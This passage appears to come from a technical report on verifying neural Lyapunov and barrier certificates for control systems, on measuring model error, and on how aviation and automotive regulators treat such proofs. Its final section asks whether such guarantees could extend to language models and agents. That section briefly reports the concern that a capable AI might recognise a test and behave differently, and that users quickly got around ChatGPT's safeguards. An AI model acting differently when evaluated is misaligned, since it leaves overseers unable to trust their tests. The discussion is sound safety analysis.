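The usual method adds an unknown disturbance w to the dynamics and requires the certificate conditions to hold for every w up to a stated size. In the running example, the state moves inwards at a rate of 0.171 when |x| = 0.9, so the set |x| ≤ 0.9 remains forward invariant if |w| never exceeds 0.171. At |x| = 0.9, an error of d = 0.1 amounts to a disturbance of 0.09, which is within this limit, but d = 0.36 amounts to 0.324, which exceeds it.

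Tolerating larger disturbances usually means certifying a smaller set. The set |x| ≤ 0.577 tolerates disturbances up to 0.385, more than twice as much, but is 36% smaller. A constant disturbance also weakens the claim about settling. If w stays at 0.1, the system comes to rest about 0.1 from the target.

A bound that depends on the state can avoid this second drawback. An error in the linear coefficient contributes d|x|, which is zero at the target, so with d = 0.1 the system still settles exactly at the target. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) computes bounds that vary with the state and the input. However, it measures the gap between a simple model and a high-fidelity simulator, so its bounds apply to a machine only if the simulator closely matches that machine.

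*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to neural certificates for systems that move in discrete steps. An ordinary certificate's value must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. In the robust version, the value must fall for every state within δ of the predicted next state. As with rounding errors, a certificate that falls by ε tolerates any shift in the next state smaller than ε/L, where L is its Lipschitz constant.

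With a time step of 0.1, the running example becomes x′ = 0.9x + 0.1x³. With the goal |x| < 0.2, V = x² falls by at least 0.0073 per step from every state between 0.2 and 0.9, and its slope there is at most 1.8, so the formula gives a tolerance of 0.0041 per step. The true tolerance is about four times as large, at 0.0171. The formula underestimates it because it combines the smallest fall, at 0.2, with the steepest slope, at 0.9.

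Wang and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant in training to favour less steep certificates. They then run the verifier Marabou repeatedly to find the largest shift for which it can prove the robust conditions.

| System | Ordinary training | Training with a Lipschitz limit | Ordinary, mean of five runs | With a limit, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0015 | 0.0084 | 0.0042 | 0.0072 |
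| Docking spacecraft | 0.0094 | 0.0172 | 0.0086 | 0.0163 |

In the main result, the pendulum's tolerance rose more than fivefold, but its average tolerance rose only by a factor of 1.7. The spacecraft's tolerance nearly doubled on both measures. When Wang and colleagues tried a lower Lipschitz limit for the spacecraft, 0.8 instead of 1, training did not converge within 12 hours.

The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and moves in steps of one second, so its tolerance of 0.0172 metres per second corresponds to an unmodelled force of about 0.2 newtons, a fifth of the maximum thrust along one axis. The pendulum's tolerance is much tighter. At an angle of 0.3 radians, gravity changes the pendulum's angular velocity by 0.22 radians per second in each step, so a tolerance of 0.0084 covers an error of only about 4% in the gravity term, and only if the rest of the model is exact.

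Random testing would have missed the weakness in the pendulum's controller. With ordinary training, the controller succeeded in every run under random shifts of up to 0.05 in the state. When an attack program chose the shifts to raise V as much as possible, shifts of up to 0.01 cut the success rate to 39%.

Wang and colleagues' method covers only shifts in the state, so they leave errors in the dynamics, sensor readings and controller output to future work. An engineer can still use the certificate for such errors after proving that their combined effect never moves the next state by more than δ.

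### Sources of error and the cost of covering them

Most of the evidence for a certificate-based safeguard concerns the model and its surroundings. Rowanhill and colleagues require 51 pieces of evidence for their barrier-function filter, and only 11 are proofs, equations or mathematical analyses.

Physical parameters such as mass, drag and motor strength are never known exactly, and they change with wear and payload. The remedy is to measure them and verify the certificate over a range of values. *Readiness Barrier Functions* (2026) tests this in simulation for drones with more rotors than they need. When the model was wrong by 20%, a barrier designed for the nominal model fell below its certified limit in 52% of cases, while a robust barrier never did. But a robust barrier wide enough to cover how drag varies with rotor speed could not certify any flight faster than 5 metres per second.

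**Disturbances and delay.** *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) allows for gusts that accelerate the drone by up to 1.5 metres per second squared and a control delay of 0.1 seconds. It also fits the drone's turning rate and lag to 108 responses of a detailed simulation instead of assuming them. The earlier drone, flying at a wall at 4 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop in still air with no delay. With the 0.1-second delay it needs 2.4 metres. If the strongest gust also pushes it towards the wall, it needs 3.85 metres, so the filter must intervene almost twice as far from the wall.

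A proof can cover much shorter delays than the system can tolerate. *Readiness Barrier Functions* certifies a delay of only 0.63 milliseconds, although its simulated drone stayed safe with delays of 5 to 20 milliseconds. If the deployed drone has a delay of 5 milliseconds, the safety case has to rely on the simulations.

**Sampled control.** A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, but a computer holds each command until the next one. For example, the system dx/dt = u with the controller u = −10x is stable in continuous time, because V = x² falls at a rate of 20x². If the computer updates u every 0.25 seconds, however, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and the system diverges. Engineers can avoid this by verifying the discrete steps, but the proof then doesn't cover what happens between steps, as with the docking spacecraft.

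Simulations in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) show a milder version of the problem. A quadrotor with a learned barrier function and an ordinary filter collided with obstacles in 5 of 576 runs, by at most 6.6 centimetres. Adding an emergency brake and a check on each discrete step prevented every collision. These additions acted on 2% to 13% of steps, and neither had its own certificate, so the collision-free result is only partly due to the barrier function.

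The proof usually assumes that the controller knows the exact state, but a real controller estimates it from sensor readings. If the drone's distance reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres and its speed reading by 0.2 metres per second, the filter needs about 0.3 metres of extra room. Alternatively, the controller can be verified together with the software that estimates the state. Each estimation error then becomes an extra state variable, which can double the dimension of the problem if every variable is estimated.

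Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, did this for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Verification was more than 11 times faster than with a learner–verifier loop, and the region of attraction was 164 times larger. The result still depends on how accurately the model represents the sensors.

When nobody can write down good equations for how a machine moves, engineers can train a network to predict its motion. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN accepts such a network in place of the equations. The engineer still has to bound how far the network's predictions can differ from the machine's actual motion.

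Suppose a network approximates the running example with an error of at most 0.02 at test points spaced 0.02 apart. The true dynamics have a slope of at most 1.43 on |x| ≤ 0.9. If the network's slope is at most 1.5, the error can grow by at most 0.03 between test points. The total error is then at most 0.05, within the tolerance of 0.171. But as in Anand and Zamani's method, the bound on the slope of the true dynamics has to come from somewhere other than the measurements.

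Some methods build a certificate directly from data, without a model. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the assumptions these methods rely on instead, such as linear dynamics or a particular class of nonlinear terms. An assessor would need evidence for those assumptions.

### Certificates for random disturbances

A bound on the worst gust can be very cautious if strong gusts are rare. Stochastic certificates use the probability of each disturbance instead. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, train a function B that is never negative and satisfies three further conditions:

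- B is at most γ at every starting state,
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and
- from any safe state, the expected value of B rises by at most β in one step.

The system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + βH). After H steps, the expected value of B is at most γ + βH. Since B is non-negative, the probability that it is 1 or more at that step is also at most γ + βH. A result about martingales extends this bound from the last step to the whole run.

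If γ = 0.01 and β = 0.0005, the system stays safe for 100 steps with probability at least 94%. This lower bound falls to 49% for 1,000 steps, and for 2,000 steps the formula gives no guarantee. The time limit is essential when the noise has no maximum size, because a system exposed to it indefinitely will eventually enter an unsafe state. A safety case that uses the certificate must therefore limit the length of each mission.

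Mathiesen and colleagues used bound propagation to verify networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For a two-variable polynomial system, they proved a safety probability of 99.2%, compared with 68.1% for the best sum-of-squares barrier. For a simple car model with three variables, they proved 87.0%, while the sum-of-squares method failed. The true probabilities may be higher, but a proof that allows a 13% chance of failure would not be enough for a real car.

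These probabilities account for the noise in the model, but not for the chance that the model of the noise is wrong. For example, the method assumes that the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. If an independent gust pushes an uncontrolled drone 1 centimetre left or right at each step, the drone is typically about 10 centimetres off course after 100 steps. A steady wind of the same strength would push it 1 metre off course.

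### Verifying the certificate during operation

A runtime monitor can check a certificate only where the system is about to go. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built one for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. At every control step, the monitor

1. reads the current state,
2. computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its control input,
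3. stops if this region contains no unsafe state,
4. otherwise searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a piece of the boundary B = 0, and checks the barrier condition on that piece and its neighbours within the region, and
5. triggers a fallback if any piece fails.

The barrier function is linear on each piece, so every check is quick. The monitor needs the limits on the control input, but not the controller's weights.

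Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. For each network, they ran 323 approaches from random starting states and also tried to verify the network in advance.

| Barrier network | Verification in advance | Runs with an alarm, looking 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead | 20 seconds ahead |
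|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | refuted in 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the network that full verification could not handle, and it raised no alarm for the two valid certificates. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. An alarm means that the barrier condition is violated somewhere in the predicted region, but the satellite might never have reached that point. Looking further ahead enlarges the region, which helps explain why the number of alarms increased.

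A safety case would need a limit on the monitor's slowest check, because an average running time can't guarantee that every check finishes in time. If the fallback needs h seconds and the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, the monitor must look h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish every check within ε. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may slow down when the system is near the boundary, where a late answer is most dangerous.

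### What a monitor cannot repair

This monitor predicts future states with the same kind of model that engineers use for verification, so it can share the model's errors. Suppose the running example has d = 0.36 and the state is 0.85. A monitor that uses the original equation predicts that the state will fall to 0.825 in 0.1 units of time and finds that V falls throughout the predicted region, but the real state rises to 0.858 in that time.

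Comparing each prediction with the next measurement would expose this error if the sensor were accurate to, say, 0.005. The alarm would come about 0.8 units of time before the state reaches 1, where harm begins. But the running example has no free control input, so the alarm helps only if the machine has a separate fallback.

Even with a fallback, an alarm can come too late for any safe action, for example when the drone is already too close to the wall to stop. Henzinger and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty of runtime monitoring. Looking further ahead gives the fallback more time but can cause more unnecessary interventions.

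The fallback needs a valid model too. A weak motor might cause the prediction error that sets off the alarm and also reduce the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared. Stopping would then take 2.67 metres instead of 2, so a fallback verified for the healthy drone could start braking too late.

### Hardware trials

Published hardware trials of formally verified neural certificates are hard to find. Two related experiments tested other parts of the approach on real robots.

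Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, flew a 38-gram quadrotor around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. Despite the title, they wrote the barrier function by hand, based on the distance to each obstacle. During flight, a neural network learned the difference between the drone's nominal model and its actual motion. The software measured the network's recent errors, chose a bound large enough to cover a set share of them, and made the filter allow for any error within that bound. Each second, it updated the network twice, the error bound ten times and the control command 100 times.

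The drone kept a safe distance from both obstacles, which shows that the method can run on a small aircraft in real time. But the guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. In their simulations, Pan and colleagues set the bound to cover the true error with a probability of only 60%, and that probability applies to a single moment, not to a whole flight with 100 commands every second.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) tested a four-legged robot and the small robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They measured how far each robot departed from a simple model, added that error to the model, and checked controllers on random simulated runs. The controllers then avoided obstacles on the real robots without further tuning. This supports measuring the model error before checking a controller, although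 these controllers had passed statistical checks rather than a proof covering every state.

### Measuring the model error

A robust certificate gives engineers a testable limit on how far the deployed system may differ from the model. In the running example, the machine's rate of change at |x| = 0.9 may differ from the model's by at most 0.171. For the docking spacecraft, no variable may differ from its predicted value by more than 0.0172 after one step.

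Roboticists call a model reachset conformant if, in every test case, the outputs it allows include all those the machine can produce. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the machine, but that a finite number of measurements can check the condition only for the recorded cases.

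Engineers add disturbances to the model that are just large enough for its possible outputs to enclose every recording from the real system. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) shows that for linear models, finding these disturbances is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extends the approach to robots whose dynamics change abruptly when they touch objects.

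Statistics can extend the bound beyond the recorded cases. Akella and colleagues draw state-input pairs independently, run the robot for one step from each, and record the largest difference from the model. By the same calculation as for certificate violations, 300 samples give 95% confidence that at most 1% of further steps drawn in the same way will exceed that difference.

If 1% of steps can exceed the error bound, a robot whose model updates ten times a second, as theirs does, could exceed it every ten seconds on average. Complete missions are better samples than single steps, as they are in tests of safety itself. Engineers would freeze the controller, run 300 independent missions under service conditions, and record the largest one-step error in each. The same calculation then gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of missions will contain an error larger than any recorded. If each mission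 lasts an hour, the test takes 300 hours.

The certificate passes if the largest recorded model error, plus the possible measurement error, is below the tolerance the verifier proved. The recorded missions must cover the payloads, weather and wear that the machine will experience in service. Engineers should also run extra tests near the edge of the certified set, where ordinary missions may rarely go. Demonstrating a very low rate of errors above the tolerance would take too many missions, so engineers who claim such a rate also need a physical reason for the bound, such as a motor that cannot exceed a known torque.

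## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

An engineer who has verified a certificate and measured the model error must still persuade an authority to accept the result. Civil aviation has the most explicit rules on when a mathematical proof counts as evidence. Those rules were written for conventional software, and the newer aviation texts on machine learning do not yet cover the systems where a certificate would matter most.

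### Formal proof under DO-333

Companies that write aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA that both US and European regulators accept. It gives each piece of software a level according to the worst effect of a failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Developers write requirements, refine them step by step into source code, and verify each step by review, analysis or testing.

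DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets applicants do part of this work by formal proof. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA study, notes that they no longer have to justify the proof as an alternative method. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller give examples of such evidence for a flight guidance system, using theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation. Applicants must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, whatever the proof covers.

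An applicant who relies on a formal method under DO-333 must show that

- the notation has a precise mathematical meaning,
- the method is sound, and
- every assumption in the analysis is stated and justified.

A learned certificate meets the first condition easily, because the solver already works on a formula. To meet the second, the applicant can cite published soundness proofs for the main algorithms, but must separately address any that assume exact arithmetic. The third is the hardest to meet, because a certificate's assumptions include the equations of motion.

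### Qualifying the verifier under DO-330

DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers the qualification of the tools that apply them. An applicant must qualify a tool that replaces or automates a verification step if nobody checks its output. According to NASA Langley's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, tools that produce formal evidence generally need qualification, but few had been qualified when Rockwell Collins began studying the problem for NASA in 2014.

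DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A verifier can miss an error but cannot insert one into the flight software, so it needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4. At TQL-5, the applicant describes what the tool must do in use and tests that it does so, without examining its source code. The verifier needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its proof to justify skipping other work on level A or B software. TQL-4 adds detailed requirements for the tool, and the applicant must verify the tool against them.

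The learner in a learner–verifier loop needs no qualification, because the verifier checks everything the learner produces. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied similar reasoning to AI-based tools when it told a conference of aviation authorities that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". An applicant could use the same argument to qualify a small proof checker instead of a large verifier.

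Qualification covers a stated use of one version of a tool, which is awkward for research tools that change every few months. But because the scope is narrow, an applicant could qualify α,β-CROWN only for small networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, and a bug in how it handles pooling layers would then be irrelevant. The test suite would still need problems with hidden violations, like those in SoundnessBench.

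### Requirements that a trained network lacks

Both documents assume written requirements. A DO-333 proof shows that a design or program meets a requirement, and a DO-330 applicant has to say which departures from requirements the tool must catch. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks fit this scheme badly because much of a network's intended behaviour comes from its training data rather than from written statements, and because nobody can trace an individual weight to the requirement it implements.

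Code coverage tests also lose their value for neural networks. In ordinary software, an instruction that no requirement-based test reaches may be an unintended function. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Cofer (2023) adds in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that such coverage cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data.

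A barrier function can supply one of the missing requirements. Suppose a network chooses the input u for the system dx/dt = x + u, whose state must stay within |x| ≤ 1. With B = 1 − x², the barrier condition holds at the boundary only if u is below −1 when x = 1 and above 1 when x = −1. These requirements concern only the network's output, so a DO-333 proof could address them. Checking whether dx/dt = x + u describes the machine is part of system development and safety assessment, which aviation covers in two separate standards, ARP4754B and ARP4761A.

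This division suits the existing rules better than a single claim that the aircraft is safe. But the network still has to meet only the requirements that someone derived from the barrier function. Zhao and colleagues' car controller met its verified requirement but still settled far from the path.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the missing requirements with learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. *CoDANN II* (2021), from a joint project between EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes the process as W-shaped. Engineers go from requirements to data and training, verify the trained model, convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft, and verify it again.

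A certificate could contribute to both checks. One objective requires measurable bounds on how well a model generalises beyond its training data. For the property in its formula, a verified certificate is stronger than a statistical bound because it covers every state in the verified region. Another requires applicants to show that converting the model has not degraded its behaviour. A proof about the trained network in exact arithmetic does not meet that objective without a bound on the deployed network's rounding error.

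Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) cite EASA's guidance among the documents that advocate formal methods as a means of compliance, both during learning and when verifying the final model. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. A neural network that flies an aircraft would usually belong at one of those levels, and many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning.

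EASA is still writing its rules on AI. In November 2025 it published its first proposed regulation, which covers AI systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that the proposal included supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments had closed by September 2026 but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

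### The ForMuLA project

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods on a real network in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake does not directly affect a flight.

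The project used statistical methods to check the quality of the data and formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), who worked on the same kind of estimator, warn in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* that this differs from stability in control theory. Monotonicity concerns how the estimate responds when inputs shift in one direction. For example, an estimator should not predict a longer life for a bearing because its vibration has increased.

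Kirov and colleagues wanted these properties to hold for all inputs. Existing tools could not check this efficiently, so they checked each property in the neighbourhood of points from the test dataset. They wrote the properties as linear constraints and combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for a counterexample. They did not bound what is lost by checking only these neighbourhoods, leaving that to future work.

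Verifying a property only around test points can leave most of the input space unchecked. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a verifier proves a property in boxes 0.1 wide around 10,000 test points. Each box fills one ten-billionth of the input space, so together they cover at most one millionth of it. The real inputs may cluster near the test points, but showing that they do requires a statistical argument. A safety certificate's conditions would also have to hold between the boxes.

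EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of its key certification objectives. It recommended no particular tool, and said the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Collins has also entered three versions of the network in the annual verifier competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still defines robustness and monotonicity as local properties around test points. A third type of property covers ranges of inputs and requires the estimate to fall within an expected range.

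The estimator's output does not change the bearing, so there is no closed loop and the proof needs no equations of motion. Cofer describes a study closer to control, in which researchers used Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The analysis was useful because it found this fault, but it concerned only single decisions. Proving that two aircraft stay apart would take an argument about their trajectories.

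### The status of ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators and companies hope to agree on a shared standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE will publish it in Europe as ED-324, and SAE International will publish it in the United States as ARP6983. The two organizations' joint committee has existed since 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US regulator in August 2025, lists June 2026 as the target for publication. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot.

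ED-324 missed that date. By June 2026, workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of the year as the new target. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

Even once published, the standard would not cover most learned controllers. The first issue covers models that are trained offline by supervised learning and do not change in service. Applicants cannot use it for software above level C. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and its analysis of what the standard lacks for that purpose is due in June 2027.

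It is less clear how these limits affect the certificate itself. A certificate used only in a proof is verification data, but a neural barrier function inside a safety filter runs on the aircraft and is therefore an airborne component. An applicant could avoid the problem by using an explicit formula as the certificate, such as the low-degree polynomials that Peruffo and colleagues' networks can represent. The applicant could then write the formula into the requirements and code it as ordinary software. The proof does not depend on where the formula's coefficients came from, although an assessor might object that they came from training.

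### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap as a set of principles, including starting with less critical functions, gaining experience with lower-risk aircraft such as drones, and keeping to existing methods where they work. The FAA will approve "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, before "learning" systems, which adapt in service.

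When existing rules do not fit a product, the applicant and the FAA negotiate an issue paper that records how the product can comply. Collins obtained one for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. It is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process, along with test results. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only part of a larger program.

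The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. A certificate would help address this concern, because a proof about the deployed controller is evidence about the product. However, most of the characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to address are statistical, such as expected error, level of confidence and completeness of the data. Another is the network's sensitivity to changes in its input, which a bound on its slope would help address. None of these characteristics corresponds directly to forward invariance, so an applicant would have to negotiate how much credit a certificate receives.

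Research for the FAA has not settled how much evidence is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) recommends formal methods as part of the evidence. It leaves out reinforcement learning and does not specify what would suffice for a given level of criticality.

### Road vehicles and industry

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding level. It recommends formal verification of individual software units at levels C and D, but does not rate the method "highly recommended". A car maker can therefore use a proof as evidence but can usually comply without one.

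ISO 26262 assigns a software tool a confidence level based on whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety error or leave one undetected, and on how likely someone is to notice the fault. A verifier could leave an error undetected, so its tool confidence level depends on the second factor.

| Chance that someone notices a false proof | Example | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
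| High | An independent checker examines every proof | TCL1 | None needed |
| Medium | A second verifier repeats some of the checks | TCL2 | Needed |
| Low | Nobody checks the verifier's answer | TCL3 | Needed, with the strictest methods |

The examples are illustrative, and an assessor might grade them differently. Two verifiers that share a bounds library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do, would deserve less credit than two independent ones. At TCL3 and ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard, but the research verifiers in this field were not developed to one.

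ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It calls for an assurance argument that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and it addresses confidence in the tools used to develop the model. A learned certificate could support such an argument, but the developer has to explain why it does.

ISO/IEC 22440, which covers functional safety and AI across industry more widely, was still a draft in June 2026. ELISA's slides highlight its appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may matter more for language models that propose certificates than for verifiers, because verifiers are conventional programs.

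ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) deals directly with formal methods for neural networks, including solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. One of the properties it defines is reachability, which concerns the states a system can get to and is close to what a barrier function proves. But the standard is about robustness, and a developer who follows it still has to justify the model of the system's surroundings.

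### Whether an authority has accepted a learned certificate

No authority is publicly known to have accepted a learned Lyapunov or barrier certificate as evidence for a fielded system, but the basis for this statement is limited. No such case appears in Bezzecchi and colleagues' comparison of the two regulators, Cofer's review of the field, EASA's 2026 account of its work or the ED-324 committee's presentation, all of which are general accounts of policy and selected projects. Nobody searched approval records, company announcements or other industries specifically for such cases for this report, and an unpublicised approval is possible.

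The nearest precedent in those accounts is Collins's altitude adviser, which shows that a regulator will agree on a means of compliance for a neural network. However, the evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of documentation and tests, with no formal certificate. Collins has also demonstrated a collision-avoidance system in which a monitor can switch from a neural network planner to a backup. This design resembles the safeguards that Rowanhill and colleagues analysed, but the demonstration does not establish that a regulator would approve it.

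Cofer thinks applicants could seek approval even at level A for networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range. They would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, through formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. This route would suit certificates well, and many verified certificates concern systems of about this size. EASA's present limits and the draft of ED-324 both rule out level A, so for now an applicant would have to persuade the FAA through an issue paper.

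### Objections under the present texts

An assessor could reject a learned flight controller solely because its criticality level or training method is out of scope. A better proof would not fix this, so the applicant would have to base the safety claim on a conventional safeguard instead or choose a less critical function.

Even if the application is within scope, the verified region may not match the approved operating conditions. Regulators describe those conditions in terms such as altitude, weather and traffic, whereas a certificate covers a set of positions, speeds and angles. The applicant has to show that every state the aircraft can reach under the approved conditions lies inside the verified region. Any conditions for which the applicant cannot show this need other evidence or an operating restriction.

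Changes after approval raise a similar problem. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who changes the computer that runs the network must analyze which objectives to meet again. A new processor may add numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the network's output, so a proof with a thin margin may no longer apply. Retraining the controller requires a new check even if the certificate stays the same.

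The most difficult objection is that DO-333 requires applicants to justify their assumptions. The 300 one-hour missions described earlier do not rule out a model error larger than the certificate's tolerance in up to 1% of missions, which is far from aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An assessor could accept every step of the proof and still refuse to rely on it at level A, unless the applicant has a physical reason why the error cannot exceed the tolerance or an independent safeguard for when it does.

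## Whether certificates could support deploying language models and agents

Engineers can describe the motion of the machines discussed so far with equations. Some researchers want comparable safety guarantees for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for agents, language models that act through tools such as web browsers, program code and robots. A barrier certificate for such a system would need a state, dynamics and an unsafe set. The text of a conversation can provide a state and even exact dynamics, but most of the harm a language model could do happens outside the text.

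### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI should have to demonstrate its safety with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and
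- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

A verified barrier certificate is a small example. The dynamics are the world model, the unsafe set provides the specification, and a solver or bound-propagation tool is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

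"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For strong guarantees, it requires a verifier at one of the top three of eleven levels. The lowest of the three needs a known limit on how much of the state space remains untested, the next needs a sound bound on the probability of failure, and the highest needs a proof short enough for people to check. A certificate proved by a sound verifier reaches at least the second of these. But the paper grades the world model separately and ranks a trained black-box simulator just above having no model at all, so an excellent verifier cannot make up for a poor world model.

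In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author, proposed a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compared the ban to the rules for selling medicines.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2025 a defender of the approach said that ARIA's projects should serve as tests of it, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. The comment appears under *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025), an essay by Ammann, another co-author of the paper. Supporters were counting on AI to greatly reduce the effort of proving theorems. AI has since become far better at theorem proving, as the Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. That progress helps most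 with the verifier, but critics object mainly to the world model and the specification.

### The dispute over world models

Ammann considers an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the most substantive criticisms. Critics argue that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that nobody can build adequate models for the AI threats that matter most. For example, to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a harmful sequence, a verifier would need to predict what any sequence could do in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

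Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, replied under Ammann's essay that nobody had proposed such a prediction. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine refuses all others. Proving this is much more feasible, but the board still has to judge which sequences are harmful, just as engineers have to choose a certificate's unsafe set.

Critics also say that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for possible errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps, but less than 0.01% for 100,000. The formula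 is sound, but someone still has to justify ε, and an opponent who looks for the model's errors can make them far more frequent.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which needs to be true but not exact. For instance, a robot's world model could include a pedestrian walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting which direction they will choose. If the robot takes half a second to stop, it must allow 1 metre for the pedestrian's movement as well as its own stopping distance.

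The same method fails for a chatbot. If the model of the world allows readers to do anything with an answer, even advice on cleaning an oven could lead a reader to mix dangerous chemicals, and only a chatbot that never answers would pass. Ruling out some of the readers' behaviour would require evidence about how people use advice. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which is the central difficulty for systems that mainly talk to people.

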